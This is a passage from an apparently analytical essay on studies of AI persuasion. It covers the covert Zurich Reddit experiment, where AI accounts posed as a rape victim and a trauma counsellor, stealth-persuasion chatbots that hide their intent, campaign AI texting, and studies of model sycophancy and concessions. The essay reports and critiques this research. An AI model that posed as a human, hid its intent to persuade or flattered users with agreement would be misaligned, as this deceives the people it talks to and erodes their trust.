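Suppose that no poster gives more than one delta. In 1,000 discussions without AI comments, 300 posters give one. In 1,000 similar discussions that an AI account joins, the AI wins 150 deltas and human commenters win 180. A researcher who counted only the AI's deltas would report a success rate of 15 per cent. But the AI's presence raised the share of posters who gave a delta by only 3 percentage points, from 30 to 33 per cent, because human commenters would have won most of the AI's deltas if it had not taken part.

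These numbers are invented, but the starting point is realistic, since about 30 per cent of the busier discussions in the forum's early years ended in a delta. In the example, the AI also reduced human deltas from 300 to 180. If the human baseline came from the same discussions, the AI would have widened its lead over humans simply by earning deltas before they could.

The Zurich team found no significant change in the human success rate between the year before the experiment and the experiment itself (*p* = 0.10). This comparison can't rule out interference, because the AI accounts posted only 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that received about 7,000. Even if they had received every delta in the discussions they joined, the human success rate across the whole forum would hardly have changed.

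A group of posts that received no AI comment would have shown how many posters changed their views anyway. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) had an untreated group in a different experiment on Reddit, reported in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. They chose 2,442 posts and comments on uncontroversial subjects, then randomly gave most of the writers a small award from either an obvious bot or an apparently human account, and gave the rest nothing. A message with each award praised the writer's logic, empathy or morals, or said the writer had won a lottery.

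Authors who won a bot's lottery wrote less over the next 12 hours than authors who received some of the other awards. Compared with the untreated group, none of the awards increased activity, and the bot's lottery award seems to have reduced it. Without that group, the results could have suggested that the other awards encouraged people to write more. The apparent reduction is tentative because Oda and colleagues ran many tests and did not correct for the number. They also recorded how other users responded to the recipients' later contributions, so they could look for effects that spread beyond the person treated.

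Their study also shows how easily post-treatment exclusion can happen. To measure changes in language, they kept only people who had written at least 50 words both before and after the award, which left 545 of the 2,442. This restriction is understandable, because they couldn't judge tone without text, but if an award discourages people from writing, it also changes who is left to analyse.

### Who is on the forum?

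One person can start several discussions. If someone who gives deltas freely wrote five of the posts in a sample, a standard confidence interval would be too narrow because it assumes the posts are independent. She might also have seen a comment from the AI in one condition before receiving a comment from another. Researchers can prevent both problems by assigning people instead of posts to conditions, so that all of a person's posts are in the same condition, and by counting each person once.

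It is harder to know whether the posters were people. Jaidka and Ahmed recount that, after the disclosure, forum members asked how the researchers could be sure their AI had not been arguing with other undisclosed bots. An automated poster might concede to everyone or to no one, and neither response would be evidence about changing human minds. Bots among the ordinary commenters would also distort the human baseline.

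Software can't reliably filter out machine-written comments. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined 223,775 comments from 149 Reddit communities. When applied to comments, one of its two detection programs could reliably recognise text from only one language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study found no sign that machine-written comments had increased faster in communities devoted to information than in others, but this doesn't show how many there were on ChangeMyView.

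*I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of how language models argue, avoided the problem by using ChangeMyView discussions from before 2016, when no commenter could have used a language model. That works for studying old arguments, but researchers running a new experiment need people who are posting now.

The Zurich team reported that no user had raised concerns about AI authorship, and took this as evidence that such text is hard to recognise. The evidence is weaker because a forum rule gave users who suspected an account reason to keep quiet. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to explain that the rule would not stop people from discussing the fake accounts under that announcement. Reddit's systems had caught 21 of the 34 accounts, probably from how they behaved rather than what they wrote.

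### What disclosure does to the forum

Revealing a covert experiment can change the community that researchers were trying to observe. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing for online mental health support, people expected that the possibility of AI authorship would make members doubt every comment, even those written without AI. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who had the same worry about ChangeMyView. She asked whether the forum could serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to other people.

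Some experimental evidence suggests that people become more wary. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to an AI with a hidden incentive, and some of them used an interface designed to expose its manipulation. All of them learned the truth at the end. Trust in AI generally fell in both groups between the start of the study and the final disclosure. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, so someone who thought she was confiding in a person might react more strongly.

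The Zurich researchers recorded deltas but never asked posters what they believed before or after, and the lack of any follow-up is now difficult to repair. Surveying the posters now would measure their original change of view together with their reaction to being deceived. A poster who had been sincerely persuaded might rightly change her mind back on learning that the commenter's experience was invented.

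Later experiments on the forum will also have a different population. Posters who remember this episode may be suspicious of every fluent comment, so a model might do worse there in 2026 than it would have in 2024, even if it argues just as well.

### Review, complaint and withdrawal

The experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussions about values. A University of Zurich ethics committee reviewed the project and warned that this study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The university told The Washington Post that such assessments are recommendations and that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project. The researchers said the committee had approved their approach and acknowledged that asking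 for consent beforehand was impractical.

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April, in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They objected to the use of undisclosed AI, which the forum's rules prohibit, and to guessing posters' personal characteristics from their histories. They listed ways the researchers had used AI, including to pose as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. They also said that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting it again. The Decoder found that the instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

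The moderators filed a complaint asking the university to apologise, investigate the study's approval and advise against publication. The committee's chair replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning and that future reviews would be stricter and involve online communities. But the university considered the risks minimal and thought the insights were too valuable to justify suppressing the results. The moderators answered that publication would reward the intrusion and encourage others to repeat it.

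Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the company banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university told Research Live that the decision was their own (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

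That decision met the moderators' main demand, but the headline figures had already spread. The 18 per cent figure comes from a draft that the researchers chose not to publish. Readers have only an extended abstract and an archive of comments without condition labels, so they cannot check the missing posts or the human baseline.

### Would consent have spoiled the test?

The researchers argued that they could not have asked for consent, because they wanted to know how people respond when they don't suspect that anyone is using AI to persuade them, as in a covert influence campaign. Anyone who had consented to an experiment on AI persuasion would have had reason to suspect it. The researchers also believed that the potential benefits of the research substantially outweighed its risks.

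The moderators replied that the research was unnecessary, citing OpenAI's test with downloaded ChangeMyView posts. The researchers had the better argument on this point, because OpenAI's test never measured whether a poster changed her mind. A field experiment could have added to that evidence, although this one was poorly designed to do so.

But researchers need more than an important question to justify skipping consent. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, a member of Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, described the usual conditions in the Horizons interview *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other method available, and the knowledge must be worth it. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst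 thought posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she admitted she might not have foreseen this as a reviewer.

She added that researchers working in a community need permission from whoever is responsible for it, just as they would ask a school's administration before running a study there. This weakens the practical argument for secrecy, because the Zurich researchers could have told the moderators about the experiment without telling individual posters. The moderators say they would have refused permission, in which case the experiment should not have taken place on their forum. They have helped other researchers, though, and one moderator told Retraction Watch that they are happy to do so, especially when researchers approach them first.

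Researchers can also obtain individual consent and still conceal a good deal from participants. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), participants agreed to take part in a study but believed they were looking at a live Reddit discussion. The researchers had generated the discussion in advance and displayed it only on the participants' screens, so nothing participants typed reached Reddit. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants learned only at the end that one of their chat partners had been an AI. The researchers then asked them whether knowing this would have changed their responses.

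Researchers can study some questions without concealing that a bot is an AI. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that their bot had this effect even when it was openly labelled as AI. The finding shows that a bot can affect a discussion without passing as a person, although a wider range of arguments is a different outcome from a changed mind.

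An experiment with consent cannot fully reproduce a covert campaign against people who suspect nothing, because its participants know that persuasion of some kind may be coming. People who agree to take part may also be more open to AI than those who refuse. Researchers can measure part of the gap by randomly varying how much participants know in advance, for example by telling some that "some replies may come from AI" and others only that the study concerns online discussion. If the two groups respond alike, complete ignorance is less likely to make a large difference.

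### A design that a community could agree to

Suppose a forum's moderators agree to a trial and announce it at the top of the page. Posters who want to take part tick a box when they submit an opinion. They learn that some replies may come from AI or from volunteers working with the researchers, that nobody will tell them which until the study is over, and that they will receive short surveys. Each person can enter one post. The researchers screen out unsuitable topics before assigning anything, then randomly assign each remaining poster to receive one of these:

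- a reply from an AI
- a reply from an experienced human member of the forum
- no additional reply, although ordinary users can still comment.

The human volunteers answer assigned posts rather than choosing their own. The volunteers and the AI reply after similar delays and under the same length limit, and neither may invent experiences or look up the poster's history. Comparing the AI with the volunteers shows which persuades better under these conditions. Comparing either with the group that received no additional reply shows whether its replies had any effect beyond what would have happened on the forum anyway.

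The analysis includes every assigned poster, even those whose posts are deleted. For the forum outcome, the researchers record whether the poster gave anyone a delta by a fixed date, and they count a deleted post without a delta as a no. For the main outcome, they privately ask each poster to rate her view from 0 to 100 when she posts, a day later and a month later. A poster who deleted her post can still answer the survey.

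Such a trial would be slow. If 30 per cent of posters who receive no additional reply give a delta to someone, and an AI reply raises this to 36 per cent, the researchers would need about 980 people per group, or nearly 3,000 posts in total, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Zurich accounts answered 1,061 posts in about four months. At that pace the trial would last 11 months, and it would take longer if few posters ticked the box.

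After the last survey, the researchers tell all participants what they received and offer to delete their data, as Hurst recommends. This offer can bias the results, because people who discover that an AI persuaded them may be more likely to withdraw. The researchers should therefore agree with participants beforehand that they will keep an anonymous count of withdrawals in each group, and calculate how far the missing answers could change the result.

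## Do effects from assigned conversations appear in ordinary chatbot use?

In most experiments on persuasion by language models, researchers decide who talks to the persuader, and participants stay because they have agreed to or are being paid. The treatment effect is therefore the effect of an assigned conversation. Outside an experiment, a voter may never discuss rent control with a chatbot. If she does, she can leave after one message, and she may hear the other side from her landlord that evening. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* lists this difference among its limitations, because its results depended on participants' willingness to engage with a chatbot that challenged them.

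### Exposure and effect per exposure

The simplest estimate of a persuader's influence on a population is a product:

average effect = *p* × *τ*

A conversation changes a population's average opinion by *pτ*, where *p* is the share of people who have the conversation and *τ* is its average effect on them. Suppose a chatbot raises support for rent control by 12 points, but only 1 per cent of a city's voters ever talk to it. Average support in the city rises by 0.12 points. A leaflet that raises support by 1 point among its readers, and that 40 per cent of voters read, raises the average by 0.4 points. The leaflet changes average support over three times as much as the chatbot does, although the chatbot's effect in a survey experiment would be 12 times as large.

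About one in 25 American participants in the *Nature* experiments changed how they said they would vote, David Rand said, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). He cautioned that voting intentions are not the same as votes. If 1 per cent of the electorate had such a conversation and responded at the same rate, about one voter in 2,500 would change their stated choice.

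The product leaves out several things. The value of *τ* has to apply to the people who would actually have the conversation, and they may differ from those who join paid studies. If mostly supporters of rent control open the chat, it may move them by 2 points instead of 12. Each repeated conversation may add less than the one before, and the effects fade between conversations. Persuaded people may also repeat the arguments to friends, which would make the total effect larger than the product.

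The psychologist Tom Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that people persuaded in one direction will probably also meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election, and that whatever led them to their original view is likely to influence them again. If landlords ran an equally good chatbot with the same reach, average support might stay the same even though many voters had changed their minds.

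### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure both whether people receive a political message and whether they accept it. They took the distinction from Zaller, who held that a person must receive a message before accepting it. They argue that most research on language models has tested only acceptance.

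In the first test of acceptance, 5,198 online participants watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should get in-state college tuition, or discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the teacher's video raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The chatbot told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI, which made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as a newer version of Claude.

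The team tested exposure by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one statement. They then offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that offer, 73 (0.9 per cent) made two or more statements.

From these figures, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video advertising. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the University of Oxford researcher Felix Simon cites the estimate as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become. But the comparison depends heavily on how much of each survey effect is assumed to carry over to real life. The team asked 12 experts what share of a video advertisement's survey effect would appear in real life. The median answer was 14 per cent,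 and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, for the advertisements, but assumed that the chatbot's whole survey effect would carry over.

The following table applies the same share to both:

| Share of the survey effect that carries over | Video advertisement, cost per persuaded voter | Chatbot, cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |
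| 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80–$120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |

The advertisement is far cheaper in every row. The same share may not be right for both, since someone typing replies to a chatbot is paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But even with the experts' median share for advertisements and 100 per cent for the chatbot, the advertisement costs $7 and the chatbot at least $48. Chen and colleagues describe their calculation as a bounding exercise and acknowledge that it may make the chatbot look better than it is. They noticed from the transcripts that people recruited through Meta were less persuadable, or less willing to engage, than their survey participants.

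Here too, a "persuaded voter" is someone who has come to agree with one policy statement. As with rent control, she may still vote the same way as before.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued by stealth

Advertisements are a poor way to recruit people for a conversation, but many people already talk to chatbots about other things. A persuader who controlled one of those chatbots would not need to recruit anybody. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this possibility in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 participants, whom a computer randomly assigned to one of three groups:

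- a custom-built chatbot that argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic naturally arose, without revealing that it was trying to persuade
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, those effects would be about 0.9 and 9 points. Kalla also expresses them as 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

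The 9 points are close to the immediate effects on policy attitudes in the large British study of 2025, so the participants do not seem to have been unusually hard to persuade. If answers followed a bell curve and everyone moved by 0.36 standard deviations, at most 14 per cent of people could cross any one dividing line. The 21 percentage points exceed that limit, so either many participants started close to the line or some moved much further than others.

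Kalla's abstract gives no margin of error for the stealth effect, but one can be roughly estimated from the sample size. If the groups were equal in size and everyone answered the final survey, the margin would be about 0.09 standard deviations, or perhaps 0.06 after adjusting for earlier ratings. The true effect could then be zero or more than twice the estimate, but it would still be well below the effect of the open conversation.

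The abstract also leaves out how often the policy came up, when participants in each group answered the outcome questions, and how many dropped out, all of which affect what the result means. It doesn't describe what participants consented to or when they learned that a chatbot had been arguing with them, which matters to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment, given the anger over covert persuasion on ChangeMyView.

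### Few arguments or weak ones?

A small effect after eight weeks could mean that the chatbot seldom had a chance to argue, or that its arguments did little when it made them. People use chatbots for recipes, homework and code, and many may never mention a particular economic policy. If people who never raised it were unaffected, we can work out how strong the chatbot's arguments must have been for everyone else by dividing 0.034 by the share who did raise it:

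| Share who discussed the policy with the stealth chatbot | Implied effect on those people |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 standard deviations |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.034 |

Stealth arguments were rare but about as powerful as the open conversation if one participant in ten discussed the policy, and about a tenth as powerful if everyone discussed it. Readers need to know which is true to judge whether people are safe from a chatbot they consult about politics every day.

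Researchers could use the chat logs to answer this question. The stealth chatbot and the unmodified one behave identically until a participant first mentions the policy, so the people who mention it should be similar in both groups. Comparing their later attitudes would give a randomised estimate of the effect per exposure. Researchers would have to define exposure by the participant's first mention, because the number of later mentions could depend on how the chatbot replied.

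A chatbot that hides its intent to persuade may make weaker arguments as well as fewer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which a shopping chatbot promoted sponsored products. About 61 per cent of participants chose one when the chatbot could promote them freely. When researchers told it to hide its intent, the figure fell to 41 per cent, which was still higher than when the products were only displayed prominently. A chatbot hiding its intent can't press its case or return to a point the user has dismissed.

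Hiding a chatbot's intent to persuade should also make it more persuasive, because people are less wary, but the evidence conflicts on how much. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its effect. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its effect, and belief still fell by 9 points. In the shopping experiment, a "Sponsored" label and a warning reduced the share who chose a promoted product by about 6 percentage points, which could have been chance. Telling people that a chatbot will try to persuade them may reduce its effect less than showing them its instructions to hide that intent.

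### Would the open conversation have lasted?

Timing may also favour the open conversation in Kalla's comparison. The stealth chatbot's arguments were spread over eight weeks, so some of their effect could have faded before the final survey, whereas the open conversation came at the end. If participants answered the survey straight afterwards, 0.36 is an immediate effect and could partly reflect politeness.

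Earlier follow-ups give an idea of how much of the effect would remain. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, about 57 per cent of the chatbot's effect on the main scale remained after five weeks. On the single question about college tuition, support first rose by about 13 percentage points, and 5 points (38 per cent) remained, so the share that lasted depended on the measure even within one experiment. In the British study of 2025, 36 to 42 per cent remained after a month. If 39 per cent remained, Kalla's effect of 0.36 would shrink to 0.14, still four times the stealth effect.

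Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14 per cent of their AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If the effect of assigned conversations faded as much, it would fall to 0.05, which a study of this size could hardly distinguish from the stealth effect of 0.034. The stealth effect would also fade if the persuasion stopped, but people might keep using the chatbot, which could try to persuade them again the next time the subject came up. To test whether repetition makes up for the smaller initial effect, researchers could keep some participants on the stealth chatbot, switch others to the unmodified one, and survey both groups a third time several months later.

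### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is a fair objection to the common practice of multiplying a 9-point effect by the number of chatbot users, which assumes that all of them will sit through an argument. But the openly persuasive conversation in Kalla's own experiment worked about as well as those in the surveys, so the survey estimates were not wrong about the effect on people who have such a conversation.

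The small stealth effect is less reassuring about companies that run popular chatbots than about election campaigns. A campaign has to pay for exposure, and Chen and colleagues showed that few people accept the invitation. A chatbot company already has its users' attention and could easily change the chatbot's instructions. An effect of 1 percentage point would not be trivial in that case. Chen and colleagues assumed that a video advertisement has a real-world effect of 0.05 percentage points, and using the experts' median would raise that only to 0.7. If 50 million voters used the chatbot and Kalla's estimate held for them, 500,000 more of them would end up on the company's side of the policy question. The estimate is too uncertain either to support that figure or to rule out the danger.

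The experiment also covered a single economic policy, and the chatbot could discuss it only when users brought it up. A persuader could have the chatbot raise the subject, which would increase exposure but also the chance that users noticed the attempt. Users probably bring up other subjects, such as health or money, more often.

People sometimes seek out conversations meant to influence them, as when they ask a chatbot for advice. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) assigned some of about 4,000 Americans to talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. Nobody told them that the assistant would try to persuade them. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending,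 but their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same. Because the conversations were assigned, the experiment can't show how many households would have sought such advice themselves. But it suggests that a chatbot can influence what people do when they want its help, even if it changes few of their beliefs.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a randomised field test of Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Across 85 shopping sites, the agent raised revenue per visitor by 10 per cent. This figure counts every visitor, including those who ignored the agent, so it reflects both how many people engaged with it and how much it affected them. But shoppers are often looking for something to buy, and an agent can raise sales by helping them find it without changing their minds. The result shows that chatbots can change behaviour at scale when people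 arrive with a use for them, which is seldom the case in political persuasion.

### The missing swing

If language models can out-argue champion debaters, we might expect to see their influence in public life by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for it in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, he reasons, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

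He also cites foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test persuasion in easy conditions, with participants who volunteer their attention, trust the chatbot by default and may not hold their views strongly. Simon had made a similar argument in September, that being persuasive is the "easy" part and getting attention is the bottleneck.

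A real effect can go undetected in an election result, because the result has no control group. If the advertisements had won Republicans half a point while the economy lost them four and a half, the polls could have missed by the same four points. Polls also register some persuasion as it happens, because a voter who changed her mind in September will give her new answer to a pollster in October. And the failure of an AI-generated video advertisement would tell us little about conversations, in which the persuader can answer objections.

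Evidence from influence operations is also limited because OpenAI can only report the ones it catches. Those it misses may be more skilful, but that possibility is not evidence that successful ones exist. Someone who believed in hidden mass persuasion could use the same reasoning to explain away any lack of evidence, so it can't be accepted without limit.

Tadepalli's evidence makes it unlikely that AI caused a large swing in 2026, and campaigns that had found a highly effective tool would have had strong reason to use it widely. The same evidence is much weaker support for the claim that a conversation has less effect outside the laboratory. Operations that nobody replied to failed because they didn't reach people, so nobody had a chance to be persuaded. The eight-week experiment is better evidence about ordinary use than any missed poll because it had a control group and could have detected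 an effect of a few points.

### Testing AI text messages

Some midterm campaigns used language models to converse with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign gives a vendor its speeches and policy papers, and the vendor's AI agent texts voters and answers those who reply. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and had conversations with about 400 people, or 1.7 per cent. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that says it trained its agents in the listening style of deep canvassing, reported more than 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts, or about 1.2 per cent. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, said 10 to 20 per cent of people who reply stay for at least an hour.

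Tadepalli cites these figures as a sign that text canvassing did not work. He attributes both the 1.7 per cent and the hour-long conversations to one campaign, but they come from different sources. Neither figure measures persuasion. CBS News reports how many people talked and for how long, but does not mention a control group or any effect on votes. One vendor's system scores each voter from 0 to 100 on how strongly they support the candidate. A rise in that score during a chat would have the same weakness as a delta, because it depends on what the voter chose to type.

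Campaigns could get randomised evidence fairly easily, since they already have lists of telephone numbers and software that decides what to send. But the obvious design, texting a random half of the list and surveying both halves after the election, would almost certainly fail to detect an effect because so few people reply. If 1.7 per cent of people have a conversation and it makes 5 per cent of them switch sides, the average effect on everyone texted is 0.085 percentage points. Detecting that would take about 5.5 million people in each half.

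Texting everyone and randomising only those who reply is more efficient. Half would talk to the persuasive agent and half to an agent that discusses something neutral, much as the Miami canvassers talked to some voters about recycling. With 35,000 conversations and 10 per cent of people answering a later survey, researchers could detect an effect of about 5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. For turnout, they could use public voting records, which cover people who ignore surveys and aren't affected by people giving polite answers, but don't show how anyone voted.

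This design estimates the effect on people who reply to a campaign's texts, and multiplying it by the reply rate gives the average effect of those conversations on the whole list. It would miss any harm the messages do among people who never answer, which could matter a great deal because they make up more than 98 per cent of the list. If being texted by a machine put off one in a thousand of them, the campaign would lose more support than its conversations had gained. To check for this, a campaign would have to send some people no texts at all, and it would again need millions of people.

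## What does it show when a language model is persuaded?

Campaigns would have to text millions of voters to detect a small effect, whereas a language model answers every message, never drops out, and can go through the same conversation a thousand times. Some researchers try to persuade models to find out how easily they give up an answer, which matters to people who rely on them for advice. Others use models as cheap substitutes for human participants. OpenAI's later persuasion tests, in which one model tries to win a game against another, also depend on what the second model concedes. In all these cases, a model's "you're right" is even weaker evidence of a changed view than a person's.

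### Why a model says "you're right"

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The chatbots therefore often agree with users who are wrong, which is called sycophancy. Lee (2026) measured sycophancy in *Room to Reconsider* by asking four small models multiple-choice questions and responding to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

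One of the models, OLMo-2 7B, opened about 80 per cent of its replies to this challenge by conceding, with phrases such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7 per cent of its correct answers. Counting the concessions would greatly overstate how often it gave way. Another model, Qwen3-4B, abandoned 13.6 per cent of its correct answers and never conceded when it kept a correct answer. How reliably a concession indicates a changed answer therefore depends on the model. Readers can also miss a model's objection. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes models that object to false claims but obscure the objection with affirmative phrasing.

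Giving way is sometimes an improvement. Qwen3-4B also corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong answers after the challenge. If it had merely switched to one of the other three options at random, it would have corrected at most a third, so it must often have worked out the answer afresh. Lee gives a formula for the net result:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Here *a* is the share of questions the model first answered correctly, *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrected, and *k* is the share of correct answers it abandoned. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or 5.7 percentage points. When Lee cut its replies off at 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it abandoned only 8.4 per cent of its correct answers but corrected just 12.3 per cent of the wrong ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. A test that counted only abandoned correct answers would rate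 the short replies as better.

A model may also repeat a claim because the claim is in its context, the text it reads before producing each reply. Users who object usually say that the model is wrong and offer another answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested these separately and found that the offered answer accounted for nearly all of the effect. Models adopted correct answers and plausible false ones alike. When Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models changed a wrong answer to a correct one, 70 to 91 per cent of the new answers repeated the user's words exactly.

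In Tran's experiments, telling a model it was wrong without offering an alternative rarely fixed its errors, which seems to conflict with Lee's result. The results probably differ because the tasks did. Tran's models had to recall short facts, while Lee's could reason at length about four options, one of which was correct.

Wrong arguments can reduce a model's accuracy more than bare wrong answers do. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), researchers attached misleading suggestions to exercises. Accuracy fell by 34 per cent of its original level when the suggestion was a faulty solution that another model had written, and by 11 and 7 per cent for two other kinds of suggestion. The models saw the suggestions along with the question, so they had no earlier answer to back down from.

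A language model can also change its answer by chance. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. Suppose a model supports rent control in 70 per cent of new conversations and opposes it in 30 per cent. Researchers ask for its view once, have a persuader argue against its answer, and ask again. If the persuader has no effect and the two answers are independent, they will differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of the time. Each difference will look like successful persuasion, because the persuader always argued against the first answer. Regression to the mean creates the same problem with human participants.

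### What can last when the weights do not change?

A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it responds to a text. An ordinary conversation leaves them as they were. "Lasting" persuasion can therefore mean several different things:

- After unrelated turns in the same conversation, the argument is still in the context, and the model processes it again for every reply. A person in the same position would be filling in the follow-up survey with the chatbot's transcript on the desk.
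- In a new conversation, the argument is gone. The same weights with the same prompt give the same probabilities as before, so nothing can last unless something else carries it over.
- Stored memory is one way to carry it over. Some chatbots save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. What lasts then depends on what the note says, and deleting the note should remove the effect.
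- Further training on the conversation changes the weights. Only here could an argument affect the model's answers to everyone, including people who never saw it.

In a small test in Tran's study, starting a new chat corrected none of the 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again, while supplying the correct answer corrected 75 to 95 per cent of them, depending on the wording. The test concerned the model's own errors rather than views that someone had argued it into. But the result is consistent with the expectation that a new conversation brings back whatever answer the weights make most likely, so a user who corrects a chatbot may have to correct it again in the next conversation.

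### After eight unrelated questions

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether a change in a model's view lasts within a conversation, as part of a study of what they call persuasion propagation. They asked a model to choose between two opposing claims, such as whether to pursue climate engineering research. They then presented an argument against its choice and asked again. After eight unrelated questions and answers, they asked a third time. They classed the view as persisted if it changed and stayed changed, faded if it changed and then reverted, and unchanged if it did not change.

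They also ran a condition with no persuasive tactic. The following table compares it with the condition in which the argument appealed to evidence:

| Model | Persisted, evidence-based argument | Persisted, no tactic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 68.4% | 51.5% | +16.8 points |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 45.9% | 32.7% | +13.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 86.7% | −6.1 points |

Llama looks like the easiest of the three to persuade if the middle column is ignored, but with that column included, it is the only one for which the argument seems to have achieved nothing. Llama showed less "persistence" with each of the five tactics than with no tactic.

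Random answers can't explain Llama's 86.7 per cent. If a model gave each of its three answers independently, with the same probability *p* of choosing the first claim, "persisted" and "faded" would each occur in *p*(1 − *p*) of trials, which is never more than 25 per cent. Llama's view faded in only 0.5 per cent of trials. Something in the procedure must have moved Llama off its first answer and kept it from returning. Llama may, for example, tend to switch when a question is repeated and then copy its latest answer from the context. Whatever the cause, a researcher without such a comparison would have called the result durable persuasion.

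Jeong and colleagues next tested whether persuasion on one subject affects work on another. A model read either a persuasive argument or neutral text of similar length, committed to a position in its own words, and then did an unrelated task. On web research it took 56 per cent longer and visited 16 per cent more sites after the persuasive argument than after the neutral text. On programming tasks it finished faster and made larger revisions.

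A changed view probably does not explain why models visited more sites after persuasion (2.4 on average) than after neutral text (2.1). Models that had no prior conversation visited 2.5, so the neutral text seems to have reduced searching, rather than the persuasion increasing it. Models searched more after an argument than after neutral text whether or not the argument had changed their stated view, and models that were easier to persuade did not show reliably larger changes in behaviour.

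In a further test, the researchers skipped the persuasion and told the model, just before the research task, that it believed or disbelieved a claim unrelated to the task. Models told that they believed the claim made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for those told that they disbelieved it. Text in the context can evidently change how a model works without giving it a reason to work differently.

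### Do actions follow the new answer?

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose actions related to the view in question. A model that said it supported banning single-use plastics might later have to choose utensils for an event, and another model judged which position the choice implied.

Between the first and second measurements, each model did one of four things. It debated another model, listened to ten rounds of persuasion, read up to 80,000 words by authors of one political leaning, or researched a subject on the web. The debates and persuasion concerned moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns, while the reading and research concerned politics. The table shows how often the models' stated views and actions changed, using the persuasion that relied on facts:

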